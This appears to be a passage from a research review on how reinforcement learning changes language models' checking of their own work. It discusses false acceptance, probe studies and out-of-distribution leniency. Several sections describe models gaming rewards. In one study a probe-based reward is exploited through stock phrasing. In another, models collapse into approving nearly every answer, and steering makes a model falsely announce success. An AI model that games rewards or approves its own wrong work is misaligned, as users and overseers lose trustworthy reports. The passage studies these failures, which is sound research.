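In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on both solving and checking reduced false acceptance. On AIME, e+ was at least 75% in each model trained only on solving and at most 29% in those trained on both, with almost no difference in solving accuracy. The two versions of each model had the same training problems and settings, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with the base models.

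Strictness alone could produce most of that drop, because nearly all the AIME solutions were wrong. The 7B model scored 75.0% on AIME and would have scored 87.5% by rejecting every solution. On MATH, though, it scored 83.8%, well above what it would have scored by approving everything (74.8%) or rejecting everything (25.2%), so it must also have become better at telling right from wrong. The improvement extended to competition problems harder than the training set, but the study didn't test other subjects.

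When Liu and colleagues trained the model to judge stored solutions from the finished solving-only model instead of its own current ones, its verdicts were much less accurate. A model's mistakes change as it learns, so training it to judge old mistakes may not prepare it to judge new ones.

Chen and colleagues went further and trained models only on checking. Half of the solutions in each training batch were correct and half were wrong, so a model that accepted every solution would be right only half the time. This balance also kept correct solutions from becoming more common during training, which would have pushed the models toward accepting. But the researchers dropped problems on which every solution was wrong, so the models got no practice on the hardest problems, where false acceptance can do the most damage.

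On average, the models trained to check solutions were about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The 7B model trained to check also wrote about a quarter as much, averaging 1,152 tokens per response against 4,458 for the one trained to solve. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check helps with solving, but learning to solve does little for checking. Training on checking gave worse results on some tests, however. On AIME 2025, the 7B model scored 11.7% after training on checking and 18.1% after training on solving. The 7B model trained to check was also hardly more accurate in its verdicts on the fixed set than the one trained to solve (69.5% against 68.8%), so the asymmetry is much weaker at that size.

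Alternating between training on solving and training on checking gave the best average results for the 1.5B and 7B models. Training on both in each step, which follows *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025), did worse than training on solving alone for the 7B model. The main tables report only solving accuracy for the combined methods, so they don't show whether these models accepted fewer wrong answers.

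### Training a separate verifier

Later updates to the solver can't change the verdicts of a separate verifier model. Wu and Raghunathan trained such a verifier from Qwen3-8B. A model can often find a mistake when it sees the correct solution, even if it can't otherwise, so they showed one copy the solution and had it criticize an attempt. They then trained another copy to give the same criticism without seeing the solution, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts.

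The researchers tested this verifier on maths problems that the original model solved less than 20% of the time. The solver revised its work for up to 20 rounds, guided by the verifier. With an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. No weights changed during these rounds, so the higher scores must have come from the revised solutions, which presumably became more convincing without becoming correct. A rise in approvals during RL could have the same cause.

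When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions the trained verifier accepted were correct about three to five times as often as those the untrained one accepted. On the easier group of problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Rewarding correct verdicts without also training the verifier to critique solutions helped only slightly. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, because the solver here also needs feedback on what to fix.

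A verifier can still accept many wrong solutions even after the share of its accepted solutions that are correct rises fivefold. Suppose it accepts half of all solutions and the correct share among them rises from 5% to 25%. The number of wrong solutions it accepts per 100 checked falls only from 47.5 to 37.5. The measured improvement also depends on the solver, since better criticism leads to more correct solutions, so it can't be converted directly into a change in e+.

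The method also worked on science questions. On those the original model had failed in every attempt, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. But Wu and Raghunathan appear to have trained a new verifier for science, so the result doesn't show that a verifier trained on maths would catch errors in an unfamiliar subject.

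## Whether the model loses the ability to spot errors or stops using it

A model that passes more wrong steps after RL may no longer detect the errors, or it may detect them and pass the steps anyway. Its written verdicts look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Raising the threshold for passing a step would restore the check if the model still detects errors, but otherwise it would mostly make the model reject good steps along with bad ones.

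Researchers look inside the network to tell whether a model has lost the ability to spot errors or stopped using it. A probe can show whether the hidden states still separate right steps from wrong ones. Researchers can also intervene by switching off part of the network or altering its hidden states, which can show whether the model's verdict depends on what they changed.

### What a probe can show

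A researcher can fit a probe before RL, then either apply it unchanged to the trained model (a frozen probe) or fit a new one to that model (a refitted probe). The results depend on how RL affected the evidence of correctness in the hidden states.

| What RL changed | Frozen probe's AUROC | Frozen probe at its old cut-off | Refitted probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of evidence the output needs | High | Still accurate | High |
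| The evidence itself, which now leans toward "correct" for every step | High | Passes many wrong steps | High |
| The direction in which the hidden states encode the evidence | Low | Unreliable | High |
| The evidence is gone | Low | Unreliable | Low |

The verdicts depend only on the distance between the evidence and the cut-off, so lowering the cut-off has the same effect as shifting all the evidence upward. Both count as a moved threshold. Training may also change the direction a probe needs to use. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a study in which GRPO rotated that direction, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before. A frozen probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

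Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe learns whatever correlates with correctness, which could be as trivial as length if wrong solutions tend to be longer. Most probes are also linear, so they can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

### A check taken apart

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced how a model checks its own answers inside its network. They used the recipe for DeepSeek's R1-Zero to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 28 from 20, 14 and 40 by calculating 40 × 14 / 20.

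RL narrowed the model's output to a rigid format in which the model lists its attempts in sequence and marks each with "(this works)" or, for a target of 28, "(not 28)". A single word, "this" or "not", therefore gives the verdict, and the researchers could examine the hidden states just before it.

They first trained a probe on each layer to predict which of the two words would follow. Accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. They took a "solved" and an "unsolved" direction from the probe and used them to search the network's weights. Each layer's feed-forward block adds vectors to the hidden state, and Lee and colleagues picked the 50 vectors per layer closest to each direction. Many of these vectors make words such as "success" and "correct", or "failed" and "incorrect", more likely. The failure words were often Chinese.

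Switching off the success vectors in the second half of the network made the model less certain, but "this" usually remained its most likely next word after a correct attempt. Switching off the failure vectors as well disrupted the check more, because those vectors push a little toward success when they are inactive. An inactive unit in this network has a slightly negative value instead of zero.

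The comparison with the target happens earlier, in the attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. When the model had just found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues switched these heads off on 300 problems that the model had solved and accepted. The model then almost always marked its correct solutions as wrong and kept searching.

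Turning off just three attention heads in layer 17 had nearly the same effect. The researchers chose the heads whose outputs most strongly activate the success vectors. With these heads off, the activations of most of those vectors fell to around zero or below. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets, and turning those off also disabled the check, so the three heads are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

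Disabling the comparison made the model too strict. Correct attempts now looked like wrong ones, and the cut-off for accepting them hadn't changed, so the model rejected more of them. RL that only damaged this comparison would not produce a permissive check. Most attempts at Countdown fail, so "not" is a sensible verdict when nothing matches the target. The result could be different in a model whose steps are mostly right, because it might accept by default and pass anything that doesn't look wrong. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a case.

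The researchers did produce false acceptances when they instead added the "solved" direction to the hidden states in layers 24 to 36, well after the three heads in layer 17. In one example the target was 46 and the model had reached 52, but it wrote "Yes, we got it!" and submitted the answer. This works much like a lower threshold, since the comparison stays in place but a constant push toward acceptance outweighs it. The evidence is thin, because the paper shows only three examples, and in one of them the model withdrew its claim.

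The base model already had the check before RL. Given five worked examples in the prompt, it solved Countdown problems in the same format, and switching off the larger group of heads disrupted its check too. Switching off only the three heads had less effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that RL strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. If so, RL improved error detection on the training task, but the study didn't compare how often the model accepted wrong answers before and after training.

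A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has similar components. Switching off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads usually made it mark a correct solution as wrong at first, but it then corrected itself. Larger models may therefore have several ways to reach the same verdict, which would make their checks harder to disable and study. Countdown is also an unusually easy case because the prompt contains the target. Checking a step against general knowledge may involve quite different parts of a network.

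### After the verdicts collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov applied a frozen probe to models whose verdicts RL had made unreliable. Training rewarded the verdict DERIVABLE even without a valid proof, and when that reward was large enough, the models gave that verdict on nearly every problem. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gave its verdict.

The problems come in pairs, each with a derivable problem and a copy made underivable by replacing a single element of one rule. Both have the same facts, number of rules and length, which makes it hard for a probe to succeed by using superficial features.

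On two-level problems, the probe was 99% accurate before RL. Ten RL runs that started from that model collapsed, four with the real checker and six with the lottery, and the resulting models recognized at most 1% of underivable problems. The original probe, without retraining, still separated underivable problems from derivable ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, or a d′ of roughly 2 to 3 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. Probes refitted to the collapsed models were at least 97.5% accurate.

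The underivable problems had moved up the probe's scale, where anything above zero counts as derivable. In runs where the model kept giving the right verdicts, underivable problems averaged between −18 and −9. In the collapsed runs they averaged between +2 and +13, while derivable ones averaged between +22 and +27. At its original cut-off, the frozen probe therefore classified 55–98% of underivable problems as derivable, much as the models did. This matches the table's case in which the evidence leans toward "correct", and it is the best evidence that RL can make a model approve almost everything without erasing the distinction between right and wrong.

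Spillover between the two kinds of problem may explain why this happens so easily. The spillover strength, s, was 1.03 in the two-level model before RL, so an update on either kind moved the verdict on underivable problems by about the same amount. Bottman and Oblomkov compare this to shifting a single bias that both kinds share, which fits Yu and colleagues' suggestion that a threshold is easy to move.

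The researchers didn't alter the hidden states, so they haven't shown that the verdict depended on the direction the probe found. The models that recovered provide some indirect evidence that the ability remained. One run at pr/b = 0.95 went from recognizing 6% of underivable problems to 81% within 40 training steps, which would be surprising if it had to learn the distinction from scratch. On three-level problems the probe was less accurate to begin with (90%), and its AUROC in the collapsed runs was 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers didn't probe the code models. The same probe might give a different result after ordinary RLVR, which doesn't reward unconfirmed approvals.

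### Using the hidden states as a check

If a model detects errors without acting on them, an outside program might be able to use that information. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Clue, a method that does this without training any weights. According to the earlier preprint, *CLUE* (2025), the program subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end. It averages these differences over past solutions known to be correct, and separately over known failures. It then judges a new solution by which average its difference is closer to.

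On the AIME 2024 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% when its final answer to each problem was the most common of 64 attempts. Voting among only the 16 answers that Clue ranked highest raised the score to 70.0%. The hidden states evidently contained useful information that a simple vote ignored, although the gain is only four more correct answers on a 30-problem test. Liang and colleagues also report improvements on science questions and a mixed set of subjects. They didn't compare a model before and after RL, so their results can't show whether training made the model use this information less.

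Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) do make that comparison in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project that has not been peer-reviewed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same question. They then fitted probes to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct. At the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.90 before RL to 0.98 after it. At phrases such as "this works" and "got it", it fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.85. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the representation of correctness as stronger at every level they measured, but the drop at these phrases doesn't fit that description. The drop is also more relevant to a model's running checks than the rise, because the model uses these phrases to approve its own work.

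The model often wrote more than one answer. In 490 cases it gave a correct answer first and ended on a wrong one. The probe's average estimate of the chance of success was 0.86 just before the correct answer and 0.15 just before the wrong one. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as evidence that the model wasn't secretly holding on to the right answer. But it also means the hidden state indicated that the last answer was probably wrong, so the model seems to have detected the error and written the answer anyway.

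They then tested whether the probe's direction influences the model. Adding it to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning changed the accuracy of the answers about as much as adding a random direction did. They conclude that researchers can use the direction to read correctness but not to control it. Their test can't settle whether the model uses the direction when it judges its work, because they measured accuracy but not whether the model accepted its answers. Pushing a hidden state toward "correct" shouldn't repair faulty arithmetic, but it might make the model accept a wrong answer, as in Lee and colleagues' examples.

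In one of the project's experiments, the probe's score replaced the external checker as the reward. In a run that started from the RL-trained model, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in 100 steps, while accuracy during training fell from 57% to 32%. A second run, which started from the model before RL, also got worse. By the end of that run, every solution contained at least three of seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "let me" and "step by step", compared with 15% of solutions from the ordinary RL model. These phrases were correlated with correct answers in the data used to fit the probe. Multiplying the score by the external checker's reward prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward.

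An AUROC of 0.98 can thus depend partly on style. When a probe is applied to a model's own solutions, its continued success after RL may only mean that correct solutions still differ in style from wrong ones. Bottman and Oblomkov's result is more convincing because they applied their probe to matched problems before the model had written anything. The experiment that used the probe as a reward tested only the 0.5-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether a larger model would exploit the probe in the same way.

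### Whether written checks affect the answer

In the networks of Yu and colleagues, a cross forces a retry, so the verdict always affects what happens next. A verdict written in prose might not, because a model can write "this is correct" after its hidden states have already determined the answer, or write "wait, that's wrong" and still give the same answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this for reasoning as a whole, using Qwen2.5 models on puzzles from ReasoningGym. It measures how much the reasoning tokens cumulatively affect the final answer, and whether the reasoning alone is enough to work out an unambiguous answer. RLVR made the models more accurate but didn't reliably raise either measure. A small amount of supervised training before RLVR could help. Adding the two measures to the reward could also help, and it achieved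 the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR.

The study doesn't examine checks separately, so it doesn't show how many of them have no effect on the answer. Long and colleagues' experiment suggests that re-checks matter a little, since suppressing them all lowered accuracy by about two points. But when a written check doesn't affect the answer, the reward does nothing to keep the check accurate. Its verdicts could become more lenient even if the model could still detect errors as well as before. A false acceptance in such a check would also do less damage than e+ suggests, because the answer wouldn't depend on it.

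### Moved threshold or lost discrimination?

The evidence for a moved threshold is strongest on tasks like those used in training. On these tasks, most of Yu and colleagues' networks and both of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models became more lenient but could still distinguish correct work from errors almost as well as before. The Datalog probe also shows that the relevant information can survive even when the verdicts no longer reflect it. In the Countdown study, a constant push toward "solved" had a similar effect.

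Lost discrimination better describes the longer multiplications and the Sudoku networks with single labels. Even there, the networks may not have lost the information. The d′ values come from the verdicts, so they would also fall if the hidden states still distinguished right from wrong but the output layer no longer read them properly. Laubrock's comparison of base and post-trained models found gaps of this kind between hidden states and answers. Yu and colleagues didn't use probes, so their results can't separate the two possibilities.

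Their networks would suit this test, since a program can label every step. Researchers could fit a probe before GRPO, then apply the frozen probe and a refitted one to the same longer multiplications afterwards. If both kept a high AUROC while e+ rose, researchers could subtract a constant along the probe's direction and see whether the network went back to rejecting wrong steps. If it did, that would show that the network still detected the errors and that its verdict could still respond to them. If even the refitted probe couldn't separate right steps from wrong ones, it would be more likely that the network had lost the ability to tell them apart, especially if a nonlinear probe also failed.

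## Why the effect can be larger outside the training distribution

A model with a more lenient check can do worse on unfamiliar tasks for two reasons. Training may have loosened the check more on those tasks than on tasks like the training tasks, in which case a test on familiar tasks understates how lenient the model has become. Or the check may be equally loose everywhere but let through more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks, because the model makes more of them. The same test would then measure the leniency accurately but understate how many mistakes get through on unfamiliar tasks.

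The argument that a permissive check does more harm outside the training distribution requires only arithmetic and a few assumptions. The evidence that the check itself becomes even more permissive there comes almost entirely from very small networks doing multiplication.

### When only the leniency carries over

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and training both makes a model better at each step and loosens its check. The table applies the formula for success with unlimited retries to invented numbers.

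| Task | μ | e− | e+ | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 97.6% | 78% |
| Familiar, after training | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 98.2% | 83% |
| Unfamiliar, before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 87.1% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar, after training | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 71.2% | 3% |

The check changes in the same way on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The only difference is that planning accuracy (μ) rises on familiar tasks and stays at 0.60 on unfamiliar ones.

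The formula is easier to follow in odds:

odds that an accepted step is correct = μ/(1 − μ) × (1 − e−)/e+

The first fraction gives the odds before checking, and the second is the factor by which the check improves them. Training cuts that factor from 4.5 to 1.65. On familiar tasks, the odds before checking rise from 9 to 32, which more than makes up for the loss. On unfamiliar tasks they stay at 1.5, and μ would have to rise from 0.60 to about 0.80 to make up for it.

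The looser check also does harm on familiar tasks, but more accurate planning masks the harm. With the new planning accuracy and the old check, the model would succeed 93% of the time instead of 83%.

Training that limits the number of attempts could still favor the looser check. With two attempts per step and μ = 0.97, the model succeeds on 83% of familiar tasks with the looser check and 81% with the stricter one. On unfamiliar tasks with the same limit, the looser check cuts the success rate roughly in half, from 5.3% to 2.5%.

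The damage also grows with task length. Over five steps with unlimited retries, success on unfamiliar tasks falls from 50% to 18%, a loss of about two thirds. Over ten steps, the loss is almost nine tenths.

The example probably exaggerates the damage in two ways. It assumes that every accepted mistake makes the task fail, but an agent that gets an error message can often go back and fix the problem. It also assumes that each retry is independent of the last. If a model makes the same mistake every time, a strict check saves few tasks, so loosening it does little harm. Such repeated mistakes may be common on hard tasks. In *Verification Mirage*, models answered questions about medical images, then answered again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it in 79% of cases.

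### Whether better steps carry over

The example's most important assumption is that μ doesn't rise on unfamiliar tasks. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give a theoretical reason to expect small gains where a model starts out weak. They analyze a common form of RLVR that rewards correct answers but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant that depends on the size of the penalty. If the constant is 20, a model that answered a question correctly 50% of the time would now do so 95% of the time. A starting rate of 1% would rise to 17%, and a rate of 0.01% would rise only to 0.2%.

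That result describes the best policy under the training objective, but only for questions that training covers. To study what happens on other questions, Ni and colleagues trained networks of 45 million parameters from scratch on puzzles with short strings of characters. Each step either replaced every character according to a fixed map or rotated the string by one place. The researchers wrote all the data, so they knew exactly what each network had seen before GRPO.

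Networks pretrained only on one-step and two-step puzzles solved no three-step puzzles, and GRPO didn't help. Once pretraining included some three-step puzzles, GRPO on two-step puzzles, but not on one-step puzzles, improved results on three-step ones. Another test used unfamiliar puzzles with a different set of characters but the same underlying map. GRPO on the familiar characters, where the network was already 98% accurate, made it worse on the unfamiliar ones. A network with 0.5 billion parameters showed the same kind of forgetting.

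Ni and colleagues measured how well networks solve puzzles but didn't test how well they check their work. Their results support keeping μ fixed in the example for tasks that have little in common with a model's earlier training. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for large language models in many cases, because their pretraining covers so much. For instance, Liu and colleagues trained maths models on solving problems, and the models also got better at competition problems harder than those in their training set.

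Gains from training can also fail to carry over when the new tasks are no harder. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) returned to the access-control problem they had used to study faulty rewards. A model must name a set of facts that is sufficient to explain why a policy allowed or blocked a request and includes no unnecessary facts. It can test altered requests against the policy and use an external tool to check whether a set of facts is sufficient.

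The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 example solutions from a simple algorithm that tries removing each fact in turn. On new requests under the same policy, 92% of its answers were exactly right. On three other policies, only 48% were exactly right, although 94% still contained enough facts to settle the decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved all 47 of the same problems with the same instructions, so the new policies weren't too difficult. The small model seems to have learned a routine for policies with ten features, since it made ten checks even on a policy with three.

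The tool calls that tested for sufficiency kept working under new policies, while the search for needless facts broke down. This gives some support to the idea that planning can fail to transfer even when checking does. But the checking here relied on an external tool that was always right, and the model had learned from examples, not from RL.

Arunkumar and colleagues ran RL on a weaker student model trained on solutions from larger models. On 24 problems used to monitor training, the share of exact answers rose from 63% to 83%, a gain of only five problems. On 64 held-out problems, it rose from 53% to 56%. A second run, from a separately trained copy of the student, fell to 6%. In both runs, the student stopped querying the policy and relied on sufficiency checks alone. The held-out problems used the same policy as the training problems, so this isn't a test outside the training distribution.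 With 25 training steps and two runs that ended so differently, the results are weak evidence about RL in general, but they do show that a gain seen during training may not survive even on new problems of the same kind.

There is little direct evidence that leniency lowers final accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Most of the networks that Yu and colleagues trained already had low accuracy on these tasks, so it could not fall much. The best test is the 16M Sudoku network with detailed labels. After GRPO, its accuracy with trace-back search rose from 70.7% to 72.2% on hard familiar puzzles and fell from 14.4% to 12.0% on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar puzzles, planning accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 83.9%) and e+ rose from 24.8% to 31.6%. This matches the pattern in the example, but the changes are small and come from one run. The 16M network with single labels solved slightly more unfamiliar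 puzzles after GRPO, even though its false acceptance rose and its planning got worse on them.

### Whether the check itself loosens further

GRPO raised e+ by more percentage points on longer multiplications than on hard familiar ones in nearly every comparison that Yu and colleagues' tables allow. This could happen even if the threshold fell by the same amount for both. If wrong steps look more plausible on longer problems, more of them lie close to the threshold, so the same drop lets more of them through.

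The next table gives an estimate of how much of the rise this explains. For each network, the calculation measures the shift in the cut-off relative to typical wrong steps on hard familiar problems, then applies the same shift to the longer problems. It uses the published error rates and assumes bell curves of equal spread.

| Network and labels | e+ on longer problems before GRPO | e+ expected from an equal shift | e+ measured after GRPO |
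|---|---|---|---|
| 1M, single | 16% | 49% | 58% |
| 4M, detailed | 6% | 34% | 62% |
| 16M, single | 1% | 9% | 80% |
| 16M, detailed | 9% | 47% | 55% |

In the 1M network and the 16M network with detailed labels, an equal shift in the cut-off predicts a value close to the measured one, so it could explain the result on longer problems without any further change to the networks' checks. In the other two networks, it predicts a value far below the measured one, so either the cut-off moved further on longer problems or wrong steps came to look more like correct ones.

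For large models, it is hard to tell from published figures whether RL raises e+ more on harder problems than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues' figures narrow down e+ only on the hardest problems. On familiar problems, the 7B model's e+ could have been anywhere from 5% to 67% before RL and from 0% to 95% after it, so the comparison can't be made for this model.

*Verification Mirage* found that as verification gets less reliable, a larger share of errors are false acceptances, which may seem to fill this gap. The study tested six openly available models that take both images and text, on five sets of medical questions. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations.

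The study measures bias as the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the number of answers judged. This bias was 12.3 points higher for every ten points of overall verifier error. But the same pattern would appear if the check were equally loose everywhere. Suppose the verifier always accepts 71% of wrong answers (e+ = 0.71) and rejects 7% of correct ones (e− = 0.07), and the datasets differ only in how many answers are wrong. More wrong answers would then mean more verification errors, nearly all of them false acceptances. Bias would rise 12.2 points for every ten-point rise in the error rate, almost exactly as the study found.

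In the study, e+ rose by 3.3 points for every ten points of verifier error, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). The result is therefore better evidence that a lenient check accepts more wrong answers when there are more of them than that the check itself becomes more lenient.

In another comparison from the study, e+ was 22 to 34 points higher on medical questions than on general ones across five models, which gives more support to a difference in the check. Medical images are probably less familiar to most of these models, which could explain the gap, but they also require finer distinctions, and hard questions can fool a model in any subject. The study didn't test models before and after RL, so it can't show whether training widened the gap.

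### Cues that stop working

A check can succeed in training without testing whether a step is right. If correct steps usually share some other feature, such as tidy formatting or a confident phrase, a model can judge by that feature instead. As long as the feature and correctness occur together, both ways of checking get the same outcome reward.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment that shows how this can go wrong, although it involves choosing actions rather than checking them. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, it succeeded about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still skillfully avoided enemies and gaps, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward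 in training, so the agent had not been taught to distinguish them.

A check that relied on such a cue would accept wrong steps that have it and reject correct steps that lack it. The model would therefore be worse at telling correct steps from wrong ones on unfamiliar tasks, and false rejections could rise along with false acceptances. Only lowering the threshold for acceptance would not increase false rejections.

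Some evidence suggests that models approve answers without using the information needed to judge them. *Verification Mirage* replaced each medical image with the most similar other image from the same kind of question. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the correct answers they had accepted with the original images. Some replacement images may have shown the same condition, so an unchanged verdict was not necessarily a mistake. But if the models had relied on details of the image, they should have withdrawn more of their correct approvals.

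Giving the model something specific to look for worked better. The model first identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. It then described that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule used the description to decide whether to keep the approval. This overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. Part of the leniency therefore seems to come from how the models check, since the same models could catch some of these errors when they had to look for a specific detail.

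RL could make models rely more on such cues if the cues are easier to learn than the real test, as in CoinRun, but whether it does is an open question. The loss of discrimination on the longer multiplications fits this explanation, but nobody has identified a cue that the networks used.

### Drift to the commonest verdict

A network may also fall back on a default answer when an input is unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often move toward a constant value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the "optimal constant solution", the prediction that would have done best in training if the network had to give the same one for every input.

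For a network that learned to label steps as correct or wrong, this constant is the share of each label in the training data. If 90% of the steps were correct, the network would drift toward giving every unfamiliar step a 90% chance of being correct. If it always writes the more likely label, it would then accept all of them.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, nearly all of them images. The more easily a small classifier could tell a test set from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the constant. In the image networks, they found that unfamiliar inputs produce hidden states that match the directions in the network's weights less well. The signal from the input therefore shrinks from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on fixed numbers built into the network. Exceptions included images altered on purpose to fool the network.

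Kang and colleagues studied networks trained on labeled examples, not with RL. With an outcome reward, the best constant verdict would be to accept, whatever the value of μ, because a model that rejects every step never reaches an answer. If the drift also occurs after RL, outcome training should make the model accept unfamiliar steps by default.

The drift would make the verdict depend less on the step being checked, so the model should accept correct and wrong steps at increasingly similar rates. The 16M multiplication network with single labels fits this only roughly. After GRPO, it accepted most steps of both kinds on longer problems, which a default verdict can explain. But it also accepted wrong steps more often than correct ones, which a default verdict can't explain.

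The network's behavior before GRPO fits even worse. It rejected most of the correct steps on longer problems, even though it had learned from labels on steps that were mostly correct and so should already have accepted by default.

If the drift causes part of the leniency, changing the mix of training examples should reduce it. Chen and colleagues, for example, train on batches with equal numbers of each verdict, so the model has no most common verdict to fall back on.

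### Whether unfamiliarity makes a model more cautious

It is just as reasonable to expect a model to become stricter on unfamiliar tasks. If a step needs strong evidence to pass, the model should reject an unfamiliar step that produces only a weak signal.

Kang and colleagues found that a default answer can be cautious. In one experiment, a network could name the object in an image or abstain. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common objects, naming the same one every time would score −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best response to give for every image. Networks trained on these rewards abstained more as the images became less familiar, and the researchers suggest using this tendency to make networks behave safely.

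That caution depends on how hard the training tasks are for the model. Suppose a model earned 1 for accepting a correct step, lost 4 for accepting a wrong one and earned 0 for rejecting. Accepting every step would earn an average of

μ − 4(1 − μ) = 5μ − 4

which is positive only if μ is above 0.80. At μ = 0.70 the best constant verdict is to reject, and at μ = 0.90 it is to accept. A model could thus lose its caution on unfamiliar tasks simply by getting better at familiar ones, even though the reward still punishes false acceptance heavily.

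Plaut argues that developers should train agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe. The CoinRun results suggest that this won't be easy. In a later version of the experiment, the agent could hand control to an expert. Asking for help whenever its preferred action had a low probability worked moderately well, so the agent was at least a little less certain when it needed help. Several more elaborate ways of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random.

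The multiplication networks give only limited support to the idea that models are naturally more cautious on unfamiliar problems. Here c is calculated from the published error rates, and a higher value means a stronger tendency to reject. Before GRPO, the 16M network with single labels was much stricter on longer problems (c = 1.66) than on hard familiar ones (c = 0.56). In the other three networks in the table, c was about the same or lower on longer problems. After GRPO, all four networks had a negative c on longer problems, which indicates a bias toward accepting.

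### An experiment that could settle the matter

To test whether RL loosens a check more on unfamiliar tasks, researchers would need to measure the same model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, before and after training. They would need a fixed set of steps for each kind of task and a program to label every step. The two sets should be about equally hard for the original model to judge, because otherwise an equal shift of the threshold could again look like a larger effect on the unfamiliar tasks. For the same reason, the comparison should use d′ and the position of the threshold as well as percentage points of e+.

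Such a test doesn't have to be very large. With 400 wrong steps of each kind before and after training, the standard error of the difference between the two rises in e+ would be at most about five percentage points. It would usually be smaller, because the model judges the same steps both times. Variation between training runs will probably be a bigger problem, so the researchers should repeat the RL several times. They should also vary the difficulty, form and domain of the tasks separately, since a check that still works on longer numbers may fail in a different subject.

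To measure the harm from a more lenient check, researchers could keep copies of the model from before and after RL and let one propose steps while the other judges them. If the trained model solves fewer unfamiliar problems with its own check than with the original model's check, the change in the check is harmful. Repeating the test on familiar problems would show whether the harm is greater on unfamiliar ones. The original model should be able to solve the unfamiliar problems perhaps a third to half of the time, so that accuracy has room to fall.

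The causes also lead to different predictions. If the model falls back on the most common verdict, training it on mostly wrong steps and directly rewarding correct verdicts should make it reject too many steps on unfamiliar tasks. If it relies on a surface cue, adding that cue to wrong steps should raise e+ even on familiar tasks. If the only change is that the threshold dropped by the same amount everywhere, raising it by that amount should restore the old error rates on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

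## Decisions about whether to act: answering, refusing and staying within limits

A step can be correct even though the model shouldn't take it. A command that deletes a customer database may run without errors. A calculation may be right in every line but use a number the user never gave. A model therefore also has to decide whether to act at all, which depends on whether the question has an answer, whether the request is harmful and whether the user has given permission.

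Developers often train this second check separately. RLVR rewards right answers, while models usually learn to refuse harmful requests from examples or human preferences. For this check, a false acceptance means acting when the model should have declined, and a false rejection means declining when it should have acted. Ordinary RLVR tasks contain little information about this decision, because nearly all of them are tasks the model should attempt. RLVR can still change how the model makes the decision, since the same weights produce both checks.

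### Why a reward for answers favours an attempt

Under the usual reward, a right answer gets 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering gets an average reward of q, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever q is above zero. Suppose that two of eight responses to a question are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six responses −0.58, so it discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

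A penalty of λ for wrong answers changes this, because an attempt then pays only if

q > λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 3, for example, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. In Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention runs, the model kept answering nearly every problem when the penalty was below the break-even value of 2.34.

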